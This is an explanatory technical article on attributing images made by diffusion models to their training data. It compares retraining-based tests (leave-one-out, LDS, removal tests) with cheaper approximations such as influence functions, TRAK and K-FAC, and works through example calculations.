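# Data attribution for generative models without gradients or retraining

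## What does it mean for a training example to influence a generated image?

Data attribution is the study of which training examples shaped a given output of a machine-learning model, such as a picture made by an image generator. One example in *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2024) is a generated picture of a motorcycle and a stop sign. The paper traces the picture back to the generator's training data, a collection of 118,287 captioned photographs called MSCOCO. When Wang and colleagues traced the motorcycle and the sign separately, their method picked out different photographs for each.

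The query is the image whose sources someone wants to find. *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2023) follows earlier work in defining an attribution method as a function that takes the query and a training set of N examples and returns one number per example, measuring that example's importance to the output.

That leaves open what "importance" means, and most of the field defines it with a counterfactual. For Wang and colleagues, a set of training images is influential if a model retrained from scratch without them can no longer produce the same picture. *Training Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2023) defines the influence of a single item as how different the output would look if the model had never trained on it. Influence in this sense is causal, so testing it requires changing the training data and holding everything else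 fixed. What must be held fixed depends on how the generator makes a picture.

### How a diffusion model makes an image

Most work on attributing images concerns diffusion models, which are neural networks that learn to remove noise. A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. One of the smaller networks in this literature, trained on thumbnail photographs in *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2025), has 35.7 million parameters.

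Training works by spoiling images and learning to repair them. The training program takes an image $x$, picks a step $t$ between 1 and 1,000, and mixes in random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The factor $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from about 1 to about 0 as $t$ grows, so $x_t$ ranges from a nearly clean picture to nearly pure static. The network receives $x_t$ and $t$, together with a caption if the model takes text, and outputs a guess $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$ at the noise, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters. The loss is the average squared error of that guess:

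$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) - \epsilon \rVert^2$$

A forward pass runs the network from input to output. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how much the loss would rise or fall if each parameter changed slightly. The gradient is the list of these values, and training uses it to move every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, so storing one for each of 50,000 training images would take about 1.8 trillion numbers for the small network above. Computing it also requires access to the parameters, which owners of commercial models rarely release.

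To generate a picture, the sampler starts from random noise, uses the network to predict the noise, removes a little of it and repeats. A number called the seed fixes the random draws, so the same parameters, caption and seed give the same picture.

At each step, the network in effect gives the direction of a small change that would make the noisy image more probable. This direction is called the score function and is unrelated to the attribution scores above. *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the result of subtracting the noisy image from the average of all the clean images that could lie under the noise, then dividing the result by the variance of the noise. The predicted noise is this direction reversed and rescaled. For a finite training set, the ideal score function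 has an exact formula, which one attribution method uses.

### What has to change, and by how much

*Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024) describes a causal chain in which people make training images, those images determine the model's parameters, and the parameters and starting noise together determine the generated image. A counterfactual test changes the training images, then generates an image from the resulting model with the same starting noise.

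Retraining alone mostly preserves the image a model generates from the same noise. Wang and colleagues rely on a finding by Georgiev and colleagues that two models trained independently on the same data turn the same noise into images that differ little. Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, still obtained strikingly similar pictures from the same seeds after 40% of the training images were deleted at random and the model was retrained from scratch. A change after a small, targeted deletion is therefore evidence that the deleted images influenced the picture. In Wang and colleagues' examples, deleting 500 well-chosen photographs, about 0.42% of the collection, was enough to make the regenerated picture deviate noticeably.

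Researchers differ in which change they measure. Some compare the two pictures, either pixel by pixel or through embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate network, such as CLIP, computes for an image so that similar images get similar lists. Others measure the change in loss, which is how much worse the retrained model is at removing noise from the query. Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, object that the loss can change without the output changing. They define influence as the average squared difference between the score functions of the original and the retrained model, measured at noisy versions of the query.

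A method can look better or worse depending on which change its evaluator counts as influence. In 2024 experiments by Wang and colleagues, deleting the 4,000 photographs that their method ranked highest raised the loss about as much as deleting the 4,000 that D-TRAK, a gradient-based method, ranked highest. But deleting the D-TRAK set changed the pixels more, with a mean squared error of 0.078 against 0.061.

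The definition also concerns sets of images, and the number of possible sets grows exponentially with the size of the collection, so practical methods score each image separately and rank the images by score. Wang and colleagues concede that this misses interactions within groups. The most obvious interaction is redundancy, where deleting any one of a hundred interchangeable photographs changes nothing.

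An experiment by Kadkhodaie and colleagues shows how far redundancy can go. They split a collection of face photographs into two sets with no image in common, trained one model on each, and started both from the same noise. With up to 100 images per set, each model reproduced its own training images. With 100,000 per set, the two models generated nearly identical faces that no longer resembled anything in either set. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025) reports the same effect with only 2,048 faces per set, provided training stops before the models begin to copy. For such a face, the whole training set can be swapped for other face photographs with little change to the output. Faces are an unusually uniform subject, however. Targeted deletion still has an effect in MSCOCO, probably because that collection is more varied and few of its photographs may contain what is needed for a given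 query.

Dai and Gifford built a generator as an ensemble, with members trained on different overlapping parts of the data, so that switching off every member trained on a source removes that source exactly. In one test they sorted about 60,000 black-and-white handwritten digits into 190 groups and generated 3,731 new digits. For 14 of these, removing any single group left every pixel unchanged. They call such pictures unattributable. Exact cases are rare, but across their 23 ensembles the largest change that any single removal could cause shrank as the training set grew. They never removed several sources together, so these pictures may still depend on the data as a whole. The results show that counterfactual influence measures how irreplaceable an example is, given everything else in the training set, which is narrower than what most people mean by a source.

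### Resemblance, memorisation and membership

Three other relations between a training image and a generated one are easy to confuse with influence.

Resemblance between a training image and a generated image is easy to see and is a reason to suspect influence, but it does not establish it. Dai and Gifford distinguish "visual" analysis, which looks for the training image most like the output, from counterfactual analysis, which examines how removing training images changes the output. The two tended to agree on small training sets. But with 8,192 handwritten digits, Dai and Gifford found training images very close to the generated digit whose removal made no perceptible difference to it.

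Memorisation means that the model reproduces a training image. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, explain that it is a real risk because a model that generates near-exact copies of its training data achieves the lowest possible loss. They argue that large models mostly avoid this because training stops early and the time before memorisation starts grows in proportion to the number of training images. In their experiments, they count a generated image as memorised if its similarity to some training image exceeds 0.6 on a scale built for detecting copies. This test measures resemblance, whereas one can ask which training images influenced any output, including the great majority that copy nothing.

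Membership means that an item was in the training set. People who cannot see the training data can only try to infer membership. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) treats this inference as a separate task from attribution, which starts with a known training set and identifies the examples that mattered for a particular query. For most queries, only a small fraction of the training examples matter much.

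### Four levels of access

Retraining for every question is infeasible, so every practical method substitutes for retraining. These methods differ in what they require from the generator and when they require it.

| Level | What the method uses | When it needs the generator's gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | The query and the training images | Never |
| Forward passes | The same, plus runs of the generator | Never |
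| Gradients in advance | Gradients or fine-tuning during a one-off preparation; afterwards forward passes or stored embeddings | Only before the first query |
| Gradients per query | A backward pass or a round of fine-tuning for each query | Every time |

Data-only methods use no gradients at any stage. Some compare CLIP embeddings of the query and the training images, which requires a trained network, but not the generator. Zhao and colleagues compare small patches of pixels. Because their method uses no model, it gives the same scores for every model trained on the same images. They accept that this looks odd for a measure of influence, and describe the result, in its narrow sense, as a principled guess at what some model trained on those images would have done.

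Methods that use forward passes run the generator but never differentiate it. Dai and Gifford's ensemble is one of these methods when it answers a query by switching members off and generating again. A developer must build the generator as an ensemble from the start, so training on partial datasets is still necessary, but it happens before any queries.

The term "gradient-free" needs qualifying for methods that use gradients only before a query arrives. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2025) starts with a slow method that takes two hours per query on 100,000 images, and trains an embedding to reproduce its rankings, after which a query takes a few seconds. TIDE, the method of Liu and colleagues, instead trains a small network on the generator's internal activations to reproduce the rankings of a gradient-based method. It can attribute an image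 in less time than the generator takes to produce one. Building either method requires access to the model.

Methods at the last level repeat their computation for each query. Serrà and colleagues fine-tune a copy of the model until it can no longer represent the query, then run forward passes over the training set to see which images that copy now fits worse. The method still needs gradients, because it requires new fine-tuning for every query.

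The less demanding levels matter most to people who cannot inspect the model, such as artists or musicians whose work may be in the training data of a proprietary generator. They also matter to developers choosing data before training, when there is no finished model to take gradients from. Choosing well can help a lot. Wu, Paschalidou and colleagues (2026) used gradients from an existing video model to select 10% of their fine-tuning clips, and fine-tuning on those clips matched or beat fine-tuning on the full set (*Motion Attribution for Video Generation*).

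An outsider with the training data and enough computing power can also train a stand-in model and take gradients from that. Zhang and colleagues found that this works well when the stand-in belongs to the same family of architectures as the target. It failed with a mismatched architecture, even when they could query the target and train the stand-in to imitate its outputs.

Nearly all of these methods are retraining-free in the sense that they produce scores without training a model on a changed dataset. To check the scores, however, Zhao and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues (in both papers) delete the top-ranked images, retrain and regenerate. Some also compare the scores with models retrained on random subsets. Zhao and colleagues used such a comparison to choose their patch sizes, so the design of their method relied on retraining, although answering a query does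 not. Wang and colleagues also applied their 2025 method to Stable Diffusion, a large public image generator, where retraining would take too much computation. There they could test only whether the fast embedding predicts the slow method's rankings, not whether deleting the top-ranked images would change the generated picture.

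## How is influence measured by retraining, and what does that cost?

The most direct way to measure the influence of a training example is to remove it, train the model again and compare the two models. This is leave-one-out retraining. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, write the influence of an example $z_k$ in a training set $D$ as

$$\mathrm{Inf}(z_k) = m(\theta(D)) - m(\theta(D \setminus z_k))$$

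Here $\theta(D)$ stands for the parameters that training on $D$ produces, and $m$ is whatever the researcher measures, such as the model's loss on the query.

Scoring a whole training set this way takes one retraining per example. That is feasible for very small models. The benchmark library *dattri* (2024), for example, includes 5,000 leave-one-out models for each of two simple classifiers of handwritten digits. Image generators take too long to train for this to be feasible. *GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) trained ten diffusion models on CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 thumbnail photographs in ten classes, leaving out a different class each time. The training took about 207 hours, or about 20 hours per model. At that rate, leaving out each photograph in turn would take about a million hours, or more than a century.

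### Why single removals are hard to detect

Retraining is noisy as well as slow. Training starts from random parameters and goes through the examples in a random order, so two models trained on identical data differ slightly. Removing one example out of thousands usually changes the model less than this randomness does. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) cites earlier work in which this noise often hid the effect of a single removal. Its own experiments are consistent with this, since predictions agreed with retraining much less when one example was removed than when many were.

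The usual remedy for variation between training runs is to train many models with the example and many without it, then compare the average losses. Researchers call this expected leave-one-out retraining. The averages converge slowly, however. If removing a photograph shifted the loss by a tenth of the typical variation between runs, it would take about 800 runs with the photograph and 800 without it for the difference to be two standard errors from zero.

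Pairing runs with and without an example removes much of the noise in measuring its influence. For each of 50 random seeds, *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on attribution at large scale, trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each lacked one example. All 51 models started from the same parameters and went through the data in the same order, except that the batch with the missing example had seven examples instead of eight. The experiment still took 2,550 training runs to measure the influence of 50 examples.

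Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that researchers should study this randomness instead of averaging it away. They treat each training run as a draw from a distribution of possible models, and define an example's influence as the difference between the distributions with and without it. That difference can be a shift in the mean, which is roughly what expected leave-one-out retraining measures. It can also be a change in variance, or a distance between the two distributions as a whole. In one curve-fitting demonstration, removing one data point shifted the average prediction most. Removing a neighbouring point shifted the average only modestly but made the retrained models' predictions differ sharply, so comparing only averages would have ranked that point too low.

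This broader definition is sensible and could matter for generators, because a training image might barely change the average output but still determine whether retrained models agree on it. Measuring this by retraining would take even more computation, since estimating a variance requires more runs than estimating a mean. Mlodozeniec and colleagues predict the changes with gradients and retrain only to check the predictions. They demonstrate the method on small regression problems and handwritten digits, which are much simpler than text-to-image generation.

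### Shapley values and datamodels

Leave-one-out retraining underestimates the influence of redundant examples, even with more runs. If a training set contains two identical photographs of a lighthouse, and either is enough for the model to draw it, both get a score of zero.

The Shapley value, an idea from cooperative game theory, handles this case by measuring what an example adds to every possible subset of the others:

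$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples and $v(S)$ is the measured behaviour of a model trained on the subset $S$. The formula is equivalent to adding the examples one at a time, crediting each with the change it causes, and averaging that credit over all possible orders. Whichever of the two lighthouse photographs is added first gets the credit, and each comes first in half the orders, so each scores one half.

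Calculating Shapley values exactly requires a model for every subset of the training data, and $N$ examples have $2^N$ subsets. Zheng and colleagues excluded both Shapley values and leave-one-out retraining from their comparison because they considered them intractable, even though their smaller training sets held only 5,000 images. Murata and colleagues cite one system that assigns Shapley-style credit in diffusion models by replacing most of the retraining with pruning and fine-tuning. That system values contributors to the model as a whole rather than tracing one generated image to its training data.

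Datamodels require less computation because they learn from many subsets at once. The researcher draws random subsets of the training data, trains a model on each and records how it behaves on the query. A regression then gives each training example a weight, which is its attribution score. The weights are fitted so that their sum over a subset predicts how a model trained on that subset behaves on the query.

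*Datamodels* (2022) tested whether a plain sum works for image classifiers, using subsets of CIFAR-10 that the regression had not seen. It trained 100 models on each subset and averaged their outputs to reduce noise. The predictions matched these averages almost perfectly. So even in a complex neural network, the effects of training examples can be close to additive when the subsets are large and random, at least for a classifier.

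Retraining takes a lot of compute because each subset of the data needs its own model. Zheng and colleagues note that retraining-based methods typically need thousands or tens of thousands of models to work well. They gave the datamodels method up to 512 diffusion models, each trained on a random half of the data, and it still did worse than a gradient-based method that used only the original model. The small number of models helps explain this result, since the regression had to estimate 5,000 weights, one for each training image, from at most 512 observations.

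### The linear datamodeling score

If a sum of scores can predict how a retrained model behaves, then retraining can also test scores that come from somewhere else. This is the idea behind the linear datamodeling score, or LDS, which *TRAK* (2023) introduced together with a gradient-based attribution method. Let $\tau_n$ be the score that some method gives to training image $x_n$ for the query $x$. For each of $M$ random subsets $D_1, \dots, D_M$, the evaluator adds up the scores of the images in the subset:

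$$g(x, D_m) = \sum_{x_n \in D_m} \tau_n$$

The evaluator also trains a model on each subset and measures its behaviour on the query, $F(x; D_m)$. The LDS is the Spearman correlation $\rho$ between the two lists, which compares only their rankings:

$$\mathrm{LDS}(x) = \rho\big(\{F(x; D_m)\}_{m=1}^{M},\ \{g(x, D_m)\}_{m=1}^{M}\big)$$

For example, a training set might contain four images, a, b, c and d, with scores of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. The evaluator draws four subsets of two images, trains a model on each and measures how well that model fits the query.

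| Subset | Predicted (sum of scores) | Predicted rank | Measured fit | Measured rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | 0.80 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| {a, c} | 0.65 | 2 | 0.6 | 3 |
| {b, d} | 0.35 | 3 | 0.7 | 2 |
| {c, d} | 0.20 | 4 | 0.3 | 4 |

The scores put two neighbouring subsets in the wrong order. The rank differences are 0, 1, 1 and 0, and their squares add up to 2, so

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{4 \times (4^2 - 1)} = 0.8$$

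A perfect ranking would give 1, and scores unrelated to the model's behaviour would give about 0.

In the example, a higher measurement means a better fit. If the evaluator records the loss instead, a better fit means a lower number, so the measured ranking reverses and the same scores get −0.8. The evaluator then has to flip the sign of either the loss or the scores. But some methods already produce scores in units of loss. One that Zheng and colleagues tested takes the average loss of models trained on an image and subtracts the average loss of models not trained on it, so a helpful image gets a negative score.

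For diffusion models, Zheng and colleagues drew 64 random subsets, each containing half the training images, and trained three models with different seeds on each subset, for a total of 192 models per dataset. They measured each model's denoising loss on the query at 1,000 noise levels, with three draws of noise at each level. A single query took 3,000 forward passes per model, or 576,000 in all. Retraining took most of the study's compute, but the same 192 models can be used to test any number of attribution methods on any number of queries.

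Three seeds per subset do not remove all the noise, and what remains pulls the LDS towards zero. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, work out by how much. Let $\lambda$ be the variance between models trained on the same subset, divided by the variance that comes from the choice of subset. For ordinary (Pearson) correlation, averaging over $R$ seeds turns a true correlation $\rho$ into

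$$\rho_R = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda / R}}$$

and the rank correlation shrinks in much the same way. For a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, they estimated $\lambda$ at 3.43. A flawless attribution method would then score about 0.68 with three seeds and 0.77 with five. For two language models the ratio was much lower, at 0.19 and 0.39. They did not measure it for diffusion models, so nobody can tell from their figures how much of a low LDS in that setting is the method's fault. Comparisons between methods on the same retrained models are safer than the absolute numbers.

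Vary and colleagues also show how to reduce the number of retrainings. An evaluator can estimate the noise from repeated runs on the same subset and subtract its contribution. This reproduced the usual five-seed score with two to five times fewer retrainings. A second correction, for bias from using few subsets, made 32 subsets as informative as 96.

### The removal test

The removal test measures something closer to what most people would want to know. The evaluator deletes the training images that a method ranks highest, retrains the model, generates the query image again from the same starting noise and compares the two images.

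The test relies on seed consistency, the tendency of retrained models to turn the same noise into nearly the same picture. This tendency holds well but not perfectly, so the evaluator needs a control, which is a model retrained with randomly chosen images removed. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, removing random images lowered the similarity between the old and new pictures by about 2% to 3%.

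Serrà and colleagues set out a version of the test in 2026 that Liu and colleagues then adopted. Each run goes as follows:

1. Train a model on the full dataset and generate 20 queries.
2. Have the attribution method rank all the training images for each query, and take the top 2% of each ranking.
3. Delete all 20 selections together and retrain from scratch.
4. Regenerate the 20 queries from their original noise, and measure how similar each new picture is to the old one.

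The evaluator repeats this for six runs with different seeds. Four measures of similarity cover everything from local structure to subject matter.

The result is an AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a picture regenerated after the method's deletions resembles its original less than one regenerated after random deletions. Suppose the similarities are 0.6 and 0.9 after the method's deletions, and 0.8 and 0.95 after random ones. The method's picture is less similar to its original in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A value of 0.5 means the method does no better than chance, and 1 means its deletions always lower the similarity more than random ones do.

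Deleting the 20 selections together greatly reduces the training needed. Liu and colleagues compared seven attribution methods over six runs per dataset. Each run needed one full model, one random control and one retrained model per method, for a total of 54 trainings per dataset. Excluding the six full models, 48 of these were retrainings, and deleting for one query at a time would have required 20 times as many. Each training took 200,000 to 300,000 parameter updates. The retrained models cannot be reused to evaluate a new attribution method, unlike the models behind an LDS, because the new method selects different images and needs its own retraining in every run.

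### How good is either test as ground truth?

Both tests involve retraining models, so they give far better evidence than checking whether the selected images look plausible, but neither measures the true influence of each training image.

For generators, the main problem with the LDS is that it usually measures how well scores predict the loss, not the picture. Results can also depend heavily on the choice of output. When Zheng and colleagues replaced the loss with the average squared size of the noise that the model predicts, the LDS of the same scores fell from about 0.23 to about 0.002. This second quantity may vary mostly at random between retrained models, or the scores may carry no information about it. In either case, a good LDS for one output is weak evidence that the scores predict another.

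The LDS also depends on the whole list of scores. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) points out that one wildly wrong score can spoil the result, because it enters the sum for every subset that contains the image. The removal test uses only the top of the ranking, so it is less sensitive to such errors, but it doesn't show whether the scores below the cut-off mean anything. It is the better test for finding the main sources of a picture, while the LDS is better for dividing a payment among all contributors, where the scores need to add up. Serrà and colleagues reject the LDS and call removal and retraining the only reliable way to judge attribution in diffusion models. That seems too strong, because their own test has difficulties as well.

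The most serious of these is the pooling. Each query's selection is 2% of the training set, but the methods tested by Liu and colleagues deleted between 21% and 33% of it in total. Most of the deleted images were therefore chosen for other queries, and a picture may change because of them. The random control does not fully correct for this, since images that matter to 19 other pictures are not a random sample. A method could in principle do well by finding images that are important to the model in general. Serrà and colleagues checked for this and found that, for most methods, the selections for any two queries shared only about 2% to 7% of their images, compared with 2% by chance. One method whose selections overlapped by 26% to 40% scored barely above chance, so repeatedly picking the same images does not easily produce a high score, though the overlap also meant that this method deleted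 fewer images.

Twenty random selections of 2% overlap very little and together cover about 33% of the training set. On ArtBench-10, a collection of paintings, selections based on CLIP similarity covered only 21%. Retraining without the selected images therefore compares methods on deletions of different sizes, which puts methods that choose the same images for several queries at a disadvantage.

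The score also depends on how much the evaluator deletes. When Liu and colleagues varied the share of training images deleted for each query on CIFAR-10, the AUC of TIDE, their fast method, rose from 0.784 at 1% to 0.858 at 2%, 0.910 at 3% and 0.938 at 5%. At 5%, twenty selections that overlapped only by chance would cover about 64% of the training set, which is far too much to measure what a few images contributed. An AUC therefore means little without the deletion budget, and the right budget probably differs from one image to the next.

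Serrà and colleagues measured an average AUC of 0.660 for CLIP similarity on CIFAR-10. Liu and colleagues, with the same protocol and three authors in common, measured 0.613 for the same method. A gap of that size between methods tested in different papers may therefore not reflect a real difference between the methods.

### Removing whole groups

Many practical questions concern groups of images, such as everything by one artist or in one style. Retraining is more manageable for groups because there are fewer of them than images, and removing a whole group has a larger effect. Murata and colleagues define a group's influence by leave-one-group-out retraining. They train one model on all the data and another without the group, then compare the two models' evidence lower bounds for the query. The evidence lower bound is a computable lower limit on the log-probability that a model assigns to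 an image. The group contributed if this bound is lower for the model trained without it.

The GUDA paper argues that adding up the scores of single images is a poor substitute for retraining without a whole group, because images in a group affect the model through shared features and their effects do not simply add. GUDA instead approximates each retrained model by fine-tuning a copy of the full model to unlearn the group. The copy learns to turn noisy images from the unwanted group into something like the most similar images from the other groups, while keeping the original model's predictions on images from those other groups. On CIFAR-10 this took 20 passes through the data, compared with 2,400 for training from scratch.

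Murata and colleagues generated 2,048 images with their CIFAR-10 model and used both GUDA and retraining to find which of the ten classes had influenced each image most. The two methods gave the same class for 72.7% of the images. GUDA took about 2 hours in total, compared with about 208 for retraining. Once GUDA's unlearned models exist, a new query needs only forward passes.

These results give limited support to the argument against adding up single scores. The summed scores of DAS, a gradient-based method, agreed with retraining on 71.6% of the pictures, which is almost as good, although DAS took 35 hours. Agreement over the full ranking of classes was weak for every method, with a rank correlation of 0.265 for GUDA. Noise in the ground truth may explain part of this weakness, since the experiment used one retrained model per missing class and the less important classes probably have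 small effects.

A second experiment used Stable Diffusion and 16 artistic styles. GUDA agreed with retraining on the most influential style for 45.6% of 320 pictures, against 33.8% for CLIP similarity. Retraining here meant fine-tuning, because training Stable Diffusion from scratch was impractical. Murata and colleagues fine-tuned the public model on 60 styles, then started again from the same public model and left one style out. Both versions kept whatever the public model had already learned about that style from its original training data, so the comparison could not measure the effect of that earlier learning.

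## How do influence functions avoid retraining, and where does their cost go?

An influence function estimates how a model would change if it were retrained without a given example, using only the model already trained. The idea comes from robust statistics, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), by Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang, adapted it to machine learning. The method estimates how the trained model would shift if an example counted slightly less, then extrapolates to removing the example entirely.

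### The derivation

Suppose training has found the parameters $\theta^*$ that minimise the average loss $\ell$ over $N$ examples. Now reduce the weight of one example, $x_j$, by a small amount $\varepsilon$:

$$\theta(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ell(\theta, x_n) - \varepsilon\,\ell(\theta, x_j)\right]$$

Setting $\varepsilon$ to 0 gives the original model, and setting it to $1/N$ removes the example completely.

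At a minimum, the gradient of the whole expression is zero. The new term disturbs this balance by $\varepsilon\nabla\ell(\theta^*, x_j)$, so the parameters have to move until the gradient of the average loss cancels it. How far they move depends on the curvature. The Hessian matrix $H$ holds the second derivatives of the average loss, and a small move $\Delta\theta$ changes the gradient by $H\Delta\theta$. Equating the two gives

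$$\Delta\theta \approx \varepsilon\,H^{-1}\nabla\ell(\theta^*, x_j)$$

With $\varepsilon = 1/N$, this estimates how the parameters would change if the example were absent. To get the change in a measurement $m$ on the query $q$, multiply by the gradient of that measurement:

$$m(\theta_{\setminus j}) - m(\theta^*) \approx \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla m(q)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(x_j)$$

The right-hand side rescales one gradient with $H^{-1}$, then takes its inner product with the other by multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results. The rescaling gives more weight to directions in which the training loss is flat, because the parameters can move a long way there without raising the loss on the other examples much. If $m$ is the loss on the query, a large positive value means that $x_j$ helped, because removing it would make the model worse at the query.

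To first order, the effect of removing several examples is the sum of their separate effects. The LDS tests the same assumption when it adds up scores over a subset.

### A case that can be checked by hand

Take the data 1, 2, 3 and 10, and fit a single number $\theta$ with the loss $(\theta - x)^2/2$. The best $\theta$ is the mean, 4. The gradient for the example 10 is $4 - 10 = -6$, and the curvature is 1, so the estimated effect of removing 10 is

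$$\frac{1}{4} \times 1 \times (-6) = -1.5$$

The mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the true change is −2. The estimate falls short because it uses the curvature of the full dataset. Each of the four numbers supplies a quarter of that curvature, and without 10 there is less resistance to moving $\theta$. The leverage $h$ measures an example's share, here 1/4, and dividing by $1 - h$ corrects the estimate:

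$$\frac{-1.5}{1 - 1/4} = -2$$

This corrected version is a one-step Newton update, which is exact here because the loss is quadratic. For the mean of $N$ numbers the leverage is $1/N$, so the correction matters less as the dataset grows.

Estimating the change in loss on a query adds a second approximation. For a query of 5, the loss at $\theta = 4$ is 0.5 and its gradient is −1. Multiplying that gradient by the exact parameter change of −2 predicts that the loss will rise by 2. It actually rises by 4, to 4.5 at $\theta = 2$, because the gradient changes as $\theta$ moves from 4 to 2.

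Neural networks are much further from the ideal case. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* notes that the derivation assumes a strictly convex loss, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, but researchers apply it to the final parameters of a model that may not have finished converging. The Hessian of such a model can have flat or downward-curving directions, which make its inverse useless or nonexistent. Most methods therefore replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which treats the network as linear in its parameters and so has no downward-curving directions. They also add a small constant $\lambda$, called damping, to the diagonal to keep the inverse stable.

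This substitution changes what the formula estimates. *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* (2024) cites a 2022 result that influence functions computed with the Gauss-Newton matrix approximate a different objective from ordinary retraining. Under that objective, the trained model adjusts to the change in one example while staying close to its existing outputs and parameters. The tests in the previous section retrain from scratch, so we should expect some disagreement with them even if the calculation is perfect.

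### Why nobody can write down the matrix

A network with 35.7 million parameters has a Hessian with about 1.3 quadrillion entries. Storing them at four bytes each takes roughly 5 petabytes. The computation needed to invert a matrix grows with the cube of its width.

Koh and Liang avoided forming the matrix by using an iterative procedure that only multiplies it by vectors, with each multiplication taking about as much computation as a gradient. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) found this procedure slow and memory-intensive. To fit in memory, each step had to estimate the curvature from a single training example, which reduced accuracy, and the procedure had to run again for every example of interest. Two other remedies have since become standard.

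Random projection shrinks the gradients. *TRAK* multiplies each gradient by a matrix of random numbers, which turns a list of millions of entries into a list of $k$ entries. A classic result, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, guarantees that inner products between the shortened lists stay close to the originals with high probability. TRAK then treats the network as a linear model whose inputs are these shortened gradients $\phi$, and scores each example with

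$$\tau_i = \phi(q)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi(x_i)\,r_i$$

where $\Phi$ stacks the shortened gradients of all the training examples and $r_i$ reflects how badly the model fits example $i$. The matrix to invert is now only $k$ by $k$. The diffusion experiments below mostly use $k = 32{,}768$, which makes a matrix of about 4.3 gigabytes. The shortened gradients of 50,000 images take up another 6.6 gigabytes, compared with about 7 terabytes for the full gradients of the small network above.

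The original TRAK also averages over several models, each trained on a random subset of the data. For diffusion models, researchers usually apply TRAK only to the model they want to explain.

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or K-FAC, keeps the gradients at full length and simplifies the matrix instead. It ignores curvature between different layers of the network, which leaves one block per layer. Within a layer, it uses the fact that the gradient of the weights is a product of two short lists: the layer's inputs $a$, and the gradient $b$ at the layer's outputs. K-FAC approximates the layer's block by

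$$G_l \approx A_l \otimes B_l, \qquad A_l = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top], \quad B_l = \mathbb{E}[bb^\top]$$

The symbol $\otimes$ stands for the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. Inverting the product requires only inverting the two small matrices separately. A layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs has 589,824 weights, so its exact block would have about 348 billion entries, while the two K-FAC matrices together have about 1.2 million.

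Both remedies introduce errors. K-FAC assumes that a layer's inputs and output gradients vary independently, which is not generally true. With random projection, it is hard to choose $k$. Mlodozeniec, Eschenhagen and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, point out that nobody has established how $k$ should grow with the size of the network, and that in the worst case it might have to grow in proportion.

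### What should a diffusion model's gradient be a gradient of?

The denoising loss is the obvious quantity to differentiate for a diffusion model, since training minimises it and the LDS usually measures it. Zheng and colleagues started with this loss when they applied TRAK, but found, by luck as they describe it, that other quantities worked better.

The version they adopted, D-TRAK, differentiates the average squared size of the predicted noise, $\lVert\epsilon_\theta\rVert^2$, and leaves out the true noise. This choice has no theoretical derivation. They tested it on CIFAR-2, a set of 5,000 photographs from two of the CIFAR-10 classes, with gradients at 100 noise levels. D-TRAK's scores predicted the loss on generated images with an LDS of 0.226, compared with 0.121 for scores built from the gradient of the loss. Even differentiating the plain average of the predicted noise values gave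 0.208. Every test measured the denoising loss as the output and changed only the differentiated quantity.

Writing out the two gradients gives a hint of the reason:

$$\nabla\lVert\epsilon_\theta - \epsilon\rVert^2 = 2(\epsilon_\theta - \epsilon)^\top\nabla\epsilon_\theta, \qquad \nabla\lVert\epsilon_\theta\rVert^2 = 2\,\epsilon_\theta^\top\nabla\epsilon_\theta$$

Both contain $\nabla\epsilon_\theta$, which measures how each output value responds to each parameter. The loss weights these responses by the model's errors. In a trained model, those errors are small and may be mostly random, so the weighted sum could lose much of the information in $\nabla\epsilon_\theta$. Zheng and colleagues tested this by using the weights $\eta\epsilon_\theta - (1-\eta)\epsilon$ and varying $\eta$ from 0 to 1. The midpoint, which is equivalent to the loss, gave the worst LDS. Results improved towards both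 ends, including the end where the weights are just the random noise the experimenter added. They admit they have no satisfactory theory for these results.

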